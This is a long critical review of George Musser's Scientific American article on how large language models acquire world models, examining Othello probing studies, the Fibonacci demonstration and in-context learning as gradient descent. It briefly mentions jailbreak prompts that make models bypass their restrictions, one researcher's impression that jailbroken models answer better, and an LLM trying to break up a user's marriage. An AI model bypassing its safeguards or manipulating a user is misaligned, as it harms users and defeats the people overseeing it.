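# George Musser's "How AI Knows Things No One Told It" (Scientific American, 2023)

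## What does the article say, and who speaks in it?

*How AI Knows Things No One Told It* is a Scientific American feature by the science writer George Musser about large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT. An LLM is a neural network trained on a great deal of text to predict the next word or word fragment. Musser asks how such a system comes to do things nobody set out to teach it, such as working through a computer program or keeping track of the pieces on a game board. Drawing on a handful of studies and the remarks of a dozen researchers, he argues that LLMs build internal models of the world and also learn from the prompts people type into them.

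The article came out in the spring of 2023, less than six months after ChatGPT's release. Musser is a contributing editor at Scientific American. His author page there lists two books, *Spooky Action at a Distance* (2015) and *Putting Ourselves Back in the Equation* (2023), and shorter pieces, many of them on physics and space.

### Publication and revisions

The article probably went online on 11 May 2023. The magazine shared it in a tweet whose address was copied by a Mastodon user called bibliolater, and the ID number in that address encodes a posting time of 16:23 UTC that day. On 12 May, *How AI Knows Things No One Told It* (2023) was the first item in the magazine's newsletter. The print version followed in September as "An AI Mystery", the title that also appears on the letters page, Scientific American's *Readers Respond to the September 2023 Issue*. In the September issue's editorial,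 Scientific American's *Narcissists, Dinosaurs, Deep-Sea Mining, and More* (2023), the editor in chief Laura Helmuth summed up Musser's thesis by writing that AIs "seem to build a model of the world". The magazine reprinted the article in a special edition of March 2025, whose contents page, Scientific American (2025), gives the original online headline.

Someone at the magazine has since changed the online text. Lifeboat Foundation's *How AI Knows Things No One Told It* (2023), a three-paragraph repost from 12 May, places the philosopher Raphaël Millière at Columbia University, while the current text gives Macquarie University in Australia. A fuller copy of the article, which a Chinese sensor-trade website posted on 18 May, shows what else changed. Excerpts that a reader posted on an American political forum the same month, under the heading *How AI Knows Things That No One Told It*, match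 the wording of that copy.

Most of the changes since May weaken a claim. The May text said that the models performed tasks "they were not trained to do" and seemed to achieve genuine understanding. The present text says that they were not *directly* trained to do the tasks and that they "sometimes" seem to achieve genuine understanding. It adds that an LLM's ability to run code breaks down when the calculation gets too complex. It also adds that models can fail when someone slightly rewords a problem, where the May text had only a passing clause about "blind spots". It drops a warning that the window for studying these systems might be closing, and adds a remark that Anthropic and some other companies have been very open. One new sentence adds a claim in the models' favor, that they combine sources in a way people would call creative in a human.

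These changes came in at least two steps. *The mystery deepens* (2023), a blog post of 22 August, quotes the article's opening paragraphs. They already contain a new aside about Alex, an African grey parrot who used words intentionally, but not the sentence that names the field of mechanistic interpretability. On 5 September, Gawrylewski (2023) was still telling readers of *Today in Science*, the magazine's daily newsletter, that the window might be closing. The rest of the changes may have come with the 2025 reprint. The present text is more careful than the earlier versions, and it is fairer to judge Musser by it.

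### What engineers understand about an LLM, and what they do not

A neural network consists of many simple arithmetic units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products, applies a simple function to the sum and passes the result on. Training adjusts the weights, which then stay fixed while the network answers a prompt. The numbers that flow through the units are called activations. They are temporary, and a new prompt produces new activations from the same weights. Scientific American writes elsewhere that such networks "strengthen and weaken neural connections as they learn"; the weights are the strengths of those connections.

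To train an LLM, a program gives the network the start of a passage of ordinary text, say "The key is in the treasure", and the network computes a probability for every word that might come next. The program then compares those probabilities with the word that actually follows. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the right word. If "chest" got a probability of 0.1, the error is −ln 0.1, or about 2.3; at 0.5 it would be about 0.7, and at 1 it would be zero. A procedure called gradient descent calculates which direction of change in each weight would reduce the error, and moves every weight a little that way. The program repeats this over hundreds of gigabytes of text.

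In the podcast *Should We Care About AI's Emergent Abilities?*, Musser tells Bushwick, the magazine's technology editor, that the network's initial training is like the fill-in-the-blank game Mad Libs. He explains that such a simple exercise can teach so much because anyone who had to complete half-finished sentences over and over would need to learn grammar, and then facts about the world. A second round of training, called fine-tuning, gets the network to reply in dialogue. GPT stands for "generative pre-trained transformer", and a transformer is a network design that uses context to interpret each word.

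Musser calls the result an "autocorrection algorithm" that chooses the most likely word. "Autocomplete" would be more accurate, and chatbots often draw at random from among the likelier words instead of always taking the top one. But he is right that engineers completely understand the code, which by his account fills only a few screens. It contains instructions for multiplying, adding and adjusting, but nothing about grammar, Othello or the colour red. Whatever an LLM can do with those things lies in its weights, which no person wrote. The editorial in Scientific American's 2025 special edition, *The AI Future Is Here*, says that new models have up to a trillion connections and that much of what happens inside them is a black box even to their makers.

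The article starts from this gap between a simple method and an opaque result. Ellie Pavlick, a researcher at Brown University, tells Musser that making these systems better or safer is a "ridiculous thing to ask ourselves to do" without knowing how they work. American Scientist's *Escaping AI’s Magic Black Box* makes much the same point about repairs, arguing that nobody can fix a malfunction in a technology they do not understand. Researchers in Pavlick's field, now called mechanistic interpretability, try to explain a network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Two of their tools matter for the article. A probe is a small separate model that researchers train to read a chosen piece of information from a network's activations. In an intervention, they change the activations in mid-computation and see whether the output changes as they predicted.

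One answer to the puzzle is that not much is going on inside an LLM. Musser states it with a phrase from the linguist Emily Bender of the University of Washington, who calls an LLM a "stochastic parrot" ("stochastic" means governed by chance). *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender and Gebru, 2021) introduced the phrase for a system that stitches sequences of words together according to probability, without any reference to meaning. On this view, readers find sense in the output because people tend to "impute meaning where there is none".

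Musser interprets the phrase more narrowly, as the claim that an LLM only regurgitates what it learned. A system that stitches words together by probability can produce sentences that nobody has ever written, so evidence that an LLM is not copying its training text answers the charge of regurgitation but not the charge about meaning. To answer the second charge, a researcher has to show something about what the network represents, which is why the studies that look inside the network matter more to the article's argument than the feats it opens with.

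### The argument in outline

The article opens with examples of what LLMs have done, including doing well on the bar exam, writing a sonnet about the Higgs boson and trying to break up a user's marriage. Musser says researchers sometimes call such things "emergent abilities", a term he uses for tasks a model can do without direct training. His main example is Millière's demonstration at New York University in March 2023, in which GPT worked through a short program for the 83rd Fibonacci number, but got the number wrong when Millière asked for it directly. Musser concludes that LLMs develop an internal complexity well beyond shallow statistics.

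He then reports three studies of what that complexity might consist of. In one, a network trained only on lists of Othello moves encoded the board. In another, networks processing a text adventure game tracked who held a key. The third found that LLMs preserve the relations between colour words even after a misleading prompt.

An idea about compression connects these examples. Musser takes it from Kenneth Li, the lead researcher on the Othello study. A network has to predict an enormous number of game records, and the most efficient way to do so is to find the rules behind them. On this account, prediction can lead to understanding, because predicting well enough requires a network to reconstruct whatever produced the data. Sébastien Bubeck of Microsoft Research extends the idea from board games to the whole Internet. He suggests that the more varied the text is, the more general the rules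 a model must find, until perhaps the only thing all the text has in common is that intelligent beings wrote it. The Othello study is evidence for the claim about board games, but the article cites no experiment that tests Bubeck's extension of it.

Musser then turns to learning from prompts. An LLM's weights are fixed by the time anyone types a question, so in the usual technical sense it should have stopped learning, yet it picks up new behaviour from examples in the prompt. Musser includes several rather different things in this category: imitating a sample answer, "jailbreak" prompts that get a model to bypass its restrictions, and "chain of thought" prompts that instruct it to write out its reasoning. He also says a 2022 study by Johannes von Oswald and colleagues, at Google Research and the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Zurich, showed that this kind of learning follows the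 same procedure as training, gradient descent.

Musser discusses the failures in two sentences near the end. He writes that LLMs can be "boneheaded" and that a slight rewording can leave them unable to solve a problem. For that reason he does not consider them artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the resourcefulness of an animal brain, though he reports that some researchers think AGI is closer than even optimists had guessed. He ends with OpenAI's secrecy about how it built GPT-4 and researchers' worry that they will not be able to study such systems properly.

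Musser's position is more moderate than the headline. In the podcast he describes a middle ground among scientists, between those who dismiss LLMs as autocorrect and those who see "Terminators in the making". He also grants that one can always trace a model's response back to its training data.

### The people quoted

Twelve researchers speak in the article. Affiliations are those in the present text.

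| Speaker | Affiliation | What the speaker contributes | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellie Pavlick | Brown University | Improving LLMs makes little sense without understanding them | View of her field |
| Melanie Mitchell | Santa Fe Institute | LLMs have challenged her views; transparency matters most for safety | Opinion |
| Yoshua Bengio | University of Montreal | LLMs are more than stochastic parrots, but probably do not model the world as humans do | Opinion |
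| Raphaël Millière | Macquarie University | Running a program takes multistep reasoning | Own demonstration |
| Kenneth Li | Harvard University | How his group read and altered the Othello network's board, and why the board is there | Own study |
| Belinda Li | M.I.T. at the time of the study | The adventure-game networks contain a representation of the game's state | Own study |
| Sébastien Bubeck | Microsoft Research | Diverse data may push a model towards intelligence | Conjecture |
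| Ben Goertzel | SingularityNET, an AI company he founded | Learning from prompts is a new sort of learning; AGI is probably not far off | Opinion |
| William Hahn | Florida Atlantic University | Jailbroken models give better answers to scientific questions | Personal impression |
| Blaise Agüera y Arcas | Google Research | Gradient descent inside an LLM must be a learned skill; tests keep finding new abilities | Comment on research from his own organisation |
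| Anna Ivanova | Georgia Institute of Technology | GPT-4 with plug-ins might lead to humanlike specialisation | Opinion |
| Dan Roberts | M.I.T. | Companies will probably publish less research | Forecast |

Only Kenneth Li and Belinda Li discuss their own published experiments. Millière describes something he did live at a conference. Pavlick carried out the colour study with Roma Patel, then her doctoral student, but Musser quotes her only once, on why the field matters. Bengio helped devise the probing technique that the Othello group used, though he talks about LLMs in general. Musser names all seven members of von Oswald's team but quotes none of them, so the comment on their result comes from a Google vice president outside the team.

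Bubeck, Agüera y Arcas and Goertzel, who all worked at companies that develop AI, make the boldest statements. Their jobs don't make them wrong, and Bubeck begins his statement with "maybe". But none of them is reporting a measurement, and a quick reader could mistake their remarks for findings like the Othello result. Bengio and Mitchell, from academic institutions, are more guarded.

Nobody in the article argues Bender's side. Musser uses her phrase, Bengio rejects it, and the closest to a sceptic is Mitchell, whom Musser introduces as someone whose doubts the models have shaken. In slides for a lecture at a Toronto hospital that November, Bender (2023) still held that LLMs "only mimic language use, without understanding" and that their fluency misleads people. Someone with that view could have accepted that the network contains an Othello board and still asked what connects the board to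 the meaning of anything. Musser himself offers two sentences on failure to balance the article, but he cites no study and quotes no one in them.

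## Do the studies it reports show that language models build models of the world?

One small network, trained only on lists of Othello moves, did build a world model in a limited sense. "World model" here means an internal representation of the state of whatever produced the data, such as the board behind a list of moves. Researchers found a representation of the board inside the network, and when they altered it, the network's predictions changed to match the altered board. The evidence about models trained on ordinary text is weaker. In the adventure-game study, the researchers read the state of the game from the networks but did not alter it, and in the colour study they did not look inside a network.

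### How probes and interventions work

To build a probe, researchers freeze a trained network, run many inputs through it and record the activations at some layer. They label each recording with a fact they already know, such as whether square E6 holds a black disc, a white disc or nothing. Then they train a small classifier to predict the label from the activations. If the classifier does well on new inputs, the activations contain information about E6.

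A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations for each possible answer and picks the answer with the highest sum. Because it can compute so little on its own, its success suggests that the network had already computed the answer. A nonlinear probe is a small neural network. It can find information in more complicated forms, but it may also compute part of the answer itself. Researchers therefore train the same probe on a network with random weights and compare the results.

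Even a very accurate probe doesn't show whether the network uses the information the probe finds. Kenneth Li's *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* (The Gradient, 2023) explains this with a story about a crow. The crow sits outside a window, where it can hear two people call out Othello moves but cannot see the board, and after many games it starts calling out legal moves too. The players then notice birdseed on the windowsill, laid out like their current position, much as a probe finds information about the board inside a network. One player rearranges the seeds, an intervention that tests whether the crow relies on them, and the crow announces a move that is legal only in the new arrangement.

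### The Othello network

In Othello, each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change to the player's colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the discs' current colours, which a list of moves does not include.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer version of GPT on 20 million computer-generated Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each game was given only as a list of squares, such as E3, D3, C4. The vocabulary had 60 "words", one for every square except the four that are full at the start. The network received no information that the squares form a grid or that discs have colours.

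After training, the network's top prediction on games it had not seen was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check whether it had memorised games, the researchers trained another copy without the games that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. This withheld a quarter of the game tree, but the error rate was still 0.02%.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. They also trained a version of the network on about 140,000 games by human players and probed it.

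| Network | Illegal top predictions | Lowest error, linear probe | Lowest error, nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 93.29% | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 5.17% | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random legal games | 0.01% | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The untrained network is the right comparison because any network's activations carry some information about the moves, enough for a probe to get about three squares in four right. Training on random games cut the nonlinear probe's error to 1.7%, while the linear probe's error never fell below 20%. Kenneth Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board, but in a form that could not be recovered by a simple weighted sum of its activations.

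For the intervention, they chose a square, say E6, and changed the activations until the nonlinear probe reported the opposite colour there. They did this with gradient descent, but applied it to the activations instead of the weights:

x′ = x − α · ∂L/∂x

Here x is the list of activations, L measures how far the probe's reading is from the board the researchers want, and α sets the step size. Editing one layer was not enough because later layers also draw on activations that still reflect the old board, so the researchers repeated the edit at each layer from the fourth onwards and let the network finish its prediction.

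If the altered board allowed, say, eight legal moves, the researchers took the network's top eight predictions and counted the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves missing from them. Over 1,000 test positions, the network's original predictions averaged 2.68 such errors when judged against the altered board. After the edit, the average was 0.12. In another 1,000 tests, with boards that no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

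This is stronger evidence than a probe provides, because the list of moves in the input stays the same throughout. A network that used only the statistics of that list would not be expected to switch to moves that suit the altered board. The impossible boards are even better evidence, since no training game could have contained a next move from them.

*How AI Knows Things No One Told It* describes this experiment well but exaggerates the result. The network became nearly perfect at predicting legal moves, but Musser calls it "a nearly perfect player". Its training games were random, so nothing in them favored good moves over bad ones, and according to the paper, the researchers did not train it to win. The version that learned from championship games might have picked up some strategy, but its top prediction was illegal about one time in twenty. If those errors were independent, it would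 make all 30 of its moves in a full game legally only about a fifth of the time (0.9483³⁰ ≈ 0.20). Musser also says that the network uses its board "to evaluate moves", roughly as a human does, but the experiment showed only that it uses the board to determine which moves the rules allow.

### Information that a network holds but does not use

In January 2024, Scientific American printed a letter from Elise Corbin, a reader in Toronto, who asked whether probes solve the "black box" problem if they can examine how an AI model produces its output. Musser replied that probes are "just one research tool". Researchers have to decide in advance what to look for, he said, and a probe shows that the information is present, "not how, or even whether, the network uses it".

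Experiments on smaller Othello networks show that he was right to be careful. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) trained networks of one to eight layers on random games. Even the one-layer network made legal moves about 95% of the time, and a linear probe could read most of the board from its activations. But when the researchers altered this internal board, the network's predictions did not change to match. One likely reason is that only the final readout comes after the single layer, and a readout that just adds up activations cannot work out which lines of discs a move would trap. A four-layer network did use its internal board to predict moves.

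The eight-layer network had the same problem in its last two layers. The probe was most accurate there, at 99.5%, but altering the network's representation of the board at that point did not change the move, apparently because the network no longer used it. Anyone relying on probe accuracy alone would have looked for the world model in the wrong layers.

The nonlinear probes in the original study also misled researchers about how the network represents the board. Musser calls the representation "convoluted", which was a fair reading of the results he had. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) examined the same network and found that the representation was simple. The original probes classified discs as black or white, but the network predicts moves for both players in turn, and the legality of a move depends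 on which discs belong to the player about to move. A black disc is "mine" on Black's turn and "yours" on White's. With the labels *mine*, *yours* and *empty*, a linear probe classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with about 75% when the labels were based on black and white.

Editing the board also became simpler. Nanda and colleagues turned one of "your" discs into one of "mine" by adding a single fixed list of numbers to the activations at each layer. This cut the errors from 2.72 to 0.10 per case, about as well as the gradient method did.

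They also found that the internal board does not explain everything the network does. From about the middle of the game, the correct set of legal moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board, and this happened more often towards the end. Late in a game most empty squares are legal moves, so the network may use a shortcut. Editing the internal board still worked then, cutting errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the network probably uses both the board and a shortcut.

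In 2025 another group fitted decision trees to the units in one of the network's middle layers and found that short rules about particular patterns of discs described roughly half of the units. So the network seems to contain many local rules as well as a representation of the board. This is messier than Kenneth Li's idea that the network compresses the games by finding the rule behind them.

### The adventure game and the colours

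In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Belinda Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) took two models already trained on ordinary English text, BART and T5, and trained them further on transcripts of a simple text adventure, in which a player opens containers and moves objects around. The models learned to predict the next action and the game's response. The researchers then tested whether a probe could recover from the models whether each fact about the game at that point, such as the chest being empty, was true, false or unknown.

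With T5, the probe got everything about a given object or pair of objects right 96.9% of the time, but even always guessing an object's most common state scored 81.8%. On the harder test of identifying the complete state of the game, the probe was entirely correct in 53.8% of cases, compared with 1.8% for the guessing method and about 11% for a probe on an untrained network. Most of the advantage came from the original training on ordinary text. When the researchers skipped that stage and trained only on the game, the figure dropped to 14.4%.

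Musser says the networks contained variables for "chest" and "you", which they updated sentence by sentence. But information about an object wasn't confined to the network's representation of the words for it. When Belinda Li and colleagues used a probe to read an object's state from the words for a different object, its results for individual objects and pairs were only one to three percentage points worse than when it used the object's own words.

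They intervened in a separate task about beakers of coloured liquid, not in the adventure game. They took two texts that began with the same beakers. In one, someone emptied the first beaker; in the other, someone emptied the second. They then copied the activations for the second beaker's description from the second text into those from the first. If the model used this information, it should now have treated both beakers as empty. After the change, 75.4% of the instructions T5 then wrote were consistent with two empty beakers, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the unaltered texts.

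That is good evidence that the model used what it had represented, but the representation was poor. The probe recovered the complete state of the beakers only 14.3% of the time, and by the paper's own account, most people would find both tasks very simple. Still, BART and T5 were language models in the ordinary sense, so in that respect this study is more relevant to Musser's larger claim than the Othello study.

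The colour study used only prompts. In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces* (2022), Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3 about 60 colour names, each with its RGB code, the three numbers that specify a colour on a screen. The list always included the six primary and secondary colours, and the other examples came from one region of the colour space, such as the reds. The model then had to name colours from another region, such as the blues.

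GPT-3 might have remembered the codes from the many colour tables on the Internet. To rule this out, the researchers rotated the whole colour space, so that every name got a new code but the distances between colours stayed the same. Musser describes this as telling the system that red was green. In a third version, the researchers assigned the codes at random.

GPT-3's first answer was right 23% of the time with the true codes, 21% with the rotated ones and 11% with the random ones. One of its top three answers was right 34%, 36% and 13% of the time. The paper's text also gives a figure of over 40%, which matches an easier version of the test with examples from all over the colour space. The largest of four smaller models scored 10%, 9% and 6% on first answers. Musser is right that GPT-3 kept the relations between colours when the codes were rotated, but he doesn't mention that its first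 answer was wrong nearly four times in five even with the true codes.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that a look-up table could hardly explain the success with rotated codes. That seems right, but the model may have simply copied names from the prompt. The scoring gave full credit for "green" when the correct answer was "dark green", so a model that found the example with the closest numbers and copied its plain colour name would have scored points, and just as many after a rotation. Patel and Pavlick themselves say that a rough sense of which numbers are close may be enough for this task. Copying is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because GPT-3 still scored 19%, 20% and 8% when they required the exact name of a colour that was not in the prompt.

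The experiment cannot support Musser's statement that these networks "construct internal representations of color", because nobody examined the networks' internals. An earlier paper by Abdou, Pavlick and colleagues, *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021), would have supported this claim better. They compared models' internal representations of colour words with a colour space based on human perception and found a significant match, closer for warm colours than for cool ones. They did not ask whether the models use this structure, and they traced part of the variation in the match to how colour words occur in text.

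### From a board game to a language model

Good predictions alone do not establish a world model. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York. The networks almost always proposed legal turns and usually found a route. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by those directions, it contained streets that could not exist. The directions also became much worse when the networks had to take detours, as one would expect if they had no coherent map. Judged only by whether their moves were legal, the taxi networks would look as good as the Othello one.

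Kenneth Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, who worked on the Othello study, proposed a stricter definition in 2025. It sets three conditions for a network to have and use a world model. First, a simple function must be able to read the state of the world from the network's activations. Second, the network's output must depend on that representation. Third, the representation must not be a trivial consequence of the data or the task. For example, finding the Othello board in a network's activations would not be evidence of a world model if the network had received the board as input. The eight-layer Othello network meets this standard fairly well, but the one-layer network does not. For the adventure game, the evidence covers only the first condition and part of the third.

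The definition is hard to apply to a general LLM because a probe needs a list of possible states. An Othello board has 64 squares with three possible states each, and Kenneth Li points out in The Gradient that the current board contains everything about the past moves that matters for predicting the next legal one. Nobody has such a list for the world that Internet text describes. Li writes that for real LLMs, researchers know at best a small fraction of the world model.

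Teaching Othello to larger models is one way to narrow the gap. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, taught it to seven, including LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. After training on more than 20 million random games, all seven made illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time, though asking for two moves in a row raised the error rate to between 2.8% and 6.2%. Earlier training on ordinary language often made the models worse at the game. For instance, after training on only 2,000 random games, GPT-2 made illegal moves 74.4% of the time if it had first learned language, compared with 49.2% if it had not.

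Yuan and Søgaard also showed that a simple mapping could closely align different models' internal representations of the same game, and they consider this stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes. It seems weaker to me than the interventions in one important respect, because it shows that the models have something in common but not that the shared part is the board or that the models use it. The models they compared had trained on only 20,000 games and still made illegal moves 27% to 38% of the time on random games.

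General LLMs get mixed results when tested on descriptions of space. *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (2026) compares models' answers to spatial tasks in eight languages. GPT-4o passed a rotation task 1.9% of the time in English and 26.9% in Korean. On a task that involved checking a rotation, it passed 76.9% of the time in English and 31.5% in Japanese, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash ranged from 81.1% in Chinese to zero in Japanese. A model that turned every description into the same internal layout and worked from that should not depend so much on the language. But GPT-4o dates from 2024 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash is a lighter model, so these scores are a poor guide to the strongest systems of 2026. The scores also measure only the models' answers, and a model can represent a layout correctly and still fail to use it, as the one-layer Othello network did with its board.

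## What do its examples of running code and learning from a prompt show?

Musser draws stronger conclusions from his remaining examples than they support. Millière's Fibonacci test cannot show whether the model calculated the answer or recalled it. The gradient-descent result is sound, but it comes from small networks trained on one narrow mathematical task.

### The Fibonacci program

When Millière typed in a program to calculate the 83rd Fibonacci number, GPT gave the right answer. When he asked for the number directly, it gave a wrong one. Those two answers were his only evidence, whereas the Othello researchers looked inside their network.

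Each Fibonacci number is the sum of the two before it: 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on. Musser does not print Millière's program, but a short one would look like this:

```
a, b = 1, 1
for i in range(81):
    a, b = b, a + b
print(b)
```

Each pass through the loop adds the two latest numbers and drops the older one. The first pass computes 1 + 1 = 2, and the 81st computes 37889062373143906 + 61305790721611591 = 99194853094755497, which has 17 digits. A mistake in any addition makes every later number wrong. If a model got each addition right 99% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would reach the right answer in about 44% of attempts (0.99⁸¹ ≈ 0.44).

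A model doing this calculation would also need somewhere to keep the running totals. Musser says nobody had coached GPT to spell out its steps, but he does not say whether it wrote them out anyway. If it did, it could have read the last two sums back from its own text. If it answered at once, it would have had only a fixed number of layers in which to do the work before the first digits appeared.

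*How AI Knows Things No One Told It* reports Millière's hypothesis that GPT formed a makeshift memory from the mechanism that interprets words by their context. This mechanism, called attention, moves information from one position in a text to another. When the network reaches the letter `b`, attention could fetch the value that an earlier line gave to `b` and add it to the activations at the current position, which would then serve as temporary storage.

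Millière does not seem to have published an account of the test. The booklet for Philosophy of Deep Learning, the New York University conference where he spoke on 26 March 2023, has an abstract of his talk. The abstract does not mention Fibonacci numbers, but it does contain the general idea. Millière argued that language models combine pieces of information through "a form of fuzzy variable binding enabled by attention mechanisms". Variable binding means linking a name, such as `b`, to its current value.

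The rival explanation is that GPT had memorised the 83rd Fibonacci number, which appears in tables on the Internet, and recalled it when given the program. Musser rejects this explanation because GPT failed when Millière asked for the number directly. But a model's recall depends on the wording of the question, and Musser himself writes that a slight rewording can make a model fail. Web pages about programming often print Fibonacci code next to its output, so the program may have been a better cue than the question. GPT might also have memorised some late terms of the sequence and done only the last few additions. And since chatbots often choose at random among likely words, a second attempt at either prompt might have ended differently.

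One demonstration on a closed model is not enough to decide between these explanations. Outsiders could not search GPT's training text for the number or probe its activations, but they could have changed the sequence. Starting the program with 3 and 7 instead of 1 and 1 gives 3, 7, 10, 17, 27 and so on. The 83rd term still takes 81 additions, but it is now 542807722170712855, which a model is much less likely to have seen. A correct answer would have been good evidence of calculation, because even a model that used memorised Fibonacci numbers as a shortcut would have had to work out 3 × the 81st plus 7 × the 82nd. If GPT had repeatedly failed on the new sequence while still succeeding on the old one, memory would have been the better explanation.

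Millière has praised this kind of check in other people's work. In a July 2023 interview, Sentience Institute's *Raphaël Millière on large language models*, he discusses a claim that GPT models had acquired a "theory of mind", the ability to keep track of what other people believe. When another researcher made small changes to the test stories that would hardly trouble a person, the models' performance collapsed. Millière concluded that the original scores had not reflected a real competence. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) likewise recommend new test items and careful controls, both of which the Fibonacci demonstration lacked, to make sure a model hasn't already seen the answers in training.

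### How a network can keep track of variables

Later work shows that the memory Millière proposed is possible. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a 12-layer transformer on 450,000 short programs. Each program has 16 lines that assign values to letters, followed by a line naming the letter whose value the network must give. For example, a program might include `b = 8`, `q = b` and `z = q`, and end by naming `z`. The network has to follow the chain from `z` back to 8 and ignore the lines that lead elsewhere. Chains can be up to four assignments long.

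The network learned this in three stages. At first it learned only that the answer should be a digit, and was right about 12% of the time. Then it picked up shortcuts, such as giving the number in the first line, which raised its accuracy to 56%. Much later in training it learned to follow the chains, and by the end it got more than 99.9% of unseen programs right.

To see how it did this, the researchers ran a second copy of each program with a different starting number, say 3 instead of 8. They copied activations from the second run into the first, one place at a time, and recorded where this changed the answer to 3. In programs that the shortcuts could not solve, the number moved along the chain from one line to the next as the computation passed through the middle layers. The researchers also found separate groups of directions in the activations for digits and for letters. Swapping only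 the digit information changed the answer as predicted in 92% of cases, and swapping only the letter information did so in 87%. The network kept using the first-line shortcut when it worked and relied on the longer method when it did not.

This is good evidence that a transformer can use its activations as a memory without anyone designing it to. But the network had trained only on programs without arithmetic or loops. The mechanism also used later layers for later links in the chain. If GPT worked the same way and wrote nothing down, it would have needed a very deep network or a shortcut to do 81 additions in a row.

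There are signs of similar machinery in models trained on ordinary text. Wu and colleagues cite a 2023 study that traced the retrieval of variables in arithmetic problems to nine attention heads and one other component of Meta's LLaMA-13B. (An attention head is one of several attention units that work side by side in a layer.) Jin and Rinard (2023) study something closer to running code in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*. They trained a transformer to predict the text of programs that steer through a grid, along with examples of each program's input and output. The training text never included the states in between, but a probe could recover them from the activations, with increasing accuracy as training went on.

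### Tracing code without tools in 2026

The ability still breaks down on complex calculations, as Musser says, although the limit has probably moved. *DuET* (2026) measured how well GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2024, could predict a program's output by working through a simplified version of the code. The method remained effective up to about 100 steps, counting each executed line as one step. The Fibonacci loop above takes more than 160 steps, though it is unusually repetitive.

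Longer and less regular programs are harder. *CodeAlchemy* (2026) tests whether models can predict the trace, a record of what happens as a program runs, for 1,050 programs in 14 languages. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, got 5.6% of the traces exactly right. This figure understates how well models handle everyday code, because the researchers picked the programs that three smaller models had found hardest and counted a whole trace as wrong if one line was wrong.

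*An Execution-Verified Multi-Language Benchmark for Code Semantic Reasoning* (2026) tests models on an easier task with real programs, identifying which functions call which others when the program runs. The best of ten models, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 72.9% on a score that penalises both missed calls and invented ones. A common mistake was to list calls from a branch that never runs, as one would expect from a model that reads the code without following its execution.

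Developers can also train for this skill directly. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) reports that adding records of running Python programs to a small model's training raised its score on predicting the output of short functions from 44.6% to 73.9%. Its score on fixing bugs in real software hardly changed, going from 18.6% to 18.4%, so a model can become much better at tracing code without becoming a better programmer. Because developers can train for tracing, a 2026 model that traces a program correctly may no longer be showing a skill that nobody set out to teach it.

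### How attention can imitate a step of training

The other puzzle Musser describes is how a model with fixed weights can learn from examples in its prompt, an ability researchers call in-context learning. The model's improvement lasts only while the examples remain in the text it is processing.

Information from the examples can reach the model's answer only through attention. For each word or word fragment, an attention layer computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at other positions and turns the results into positive weights that add up to one. It then multiplies each value by its weight and adds the sum to the activations at the current position. In Millière and Buckner's example, "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention lets the network connect "it" with "class".

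von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, the study behind Musser's claim, simplified this by leaving out the step that makes the weights positive and has them add up to one. What remains is called linear attention. They proved that a single layer of it can produce exactly the same prediction as one step of gradient descent on a regression problem, which means fitting a formula to pairs of inputs and outputs.

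Suppose the prompt contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), and then asks for the output that goes with 3. A simple model predicts y = wx, with a single weight w. Its error on N pairs is

L(w) = (1/2N) · Σ (wxᵢ − yᵢ)²

and one step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes w by

Δw = −(η/N) · Σ (wxᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ

If w starts at 0 and η = 0.4, it changes by 0.2 × (2·1 + 4·2) = 2. The new weight is 2, so the prediction for 3 is 6.

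Linear attention gets to 6 without computing a new weight. It uses each example's input as the key, its output as the value, and the new input, 3, as the query. For each example it multiplies value, key and query together, and then it scales the sum by η/N:

0.2 × (2·1·3 + 4·2·3) = 0.2 × 30 = 6

The two calculations are the same sum done in a different order. Gradient descent combines the examples into a weight and then multiplies it by 3, while attention multiplies each term by 3 before adding them up.

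Each additional layer can carry out another step. With a learning rate of 0.2, for instance, the first step gives a weight of only 1 and a prediction of 3. The first layer can also subtract its predictions for the examples from their actual outputs, leaving 1 and 2 instead of 2 and 4. A second layer that does the same calculation on these remainders adds 1.5 to the prediction, bringing it to 4.5, and further layers bring it closer to 6.

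### What the result covers

Von Oswald and colleagues tested whether training finds suitable weights, since a proof that such weights exist does not show that it will. They trained networks on a stream of random regression problems, mostly with ten examples per problem and ten numbers in each input. A trained single layer made almost the same predictions as one step of gradient descent, even on inputs of a different size than in training. Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent because they also learned to rescale the data between steps.

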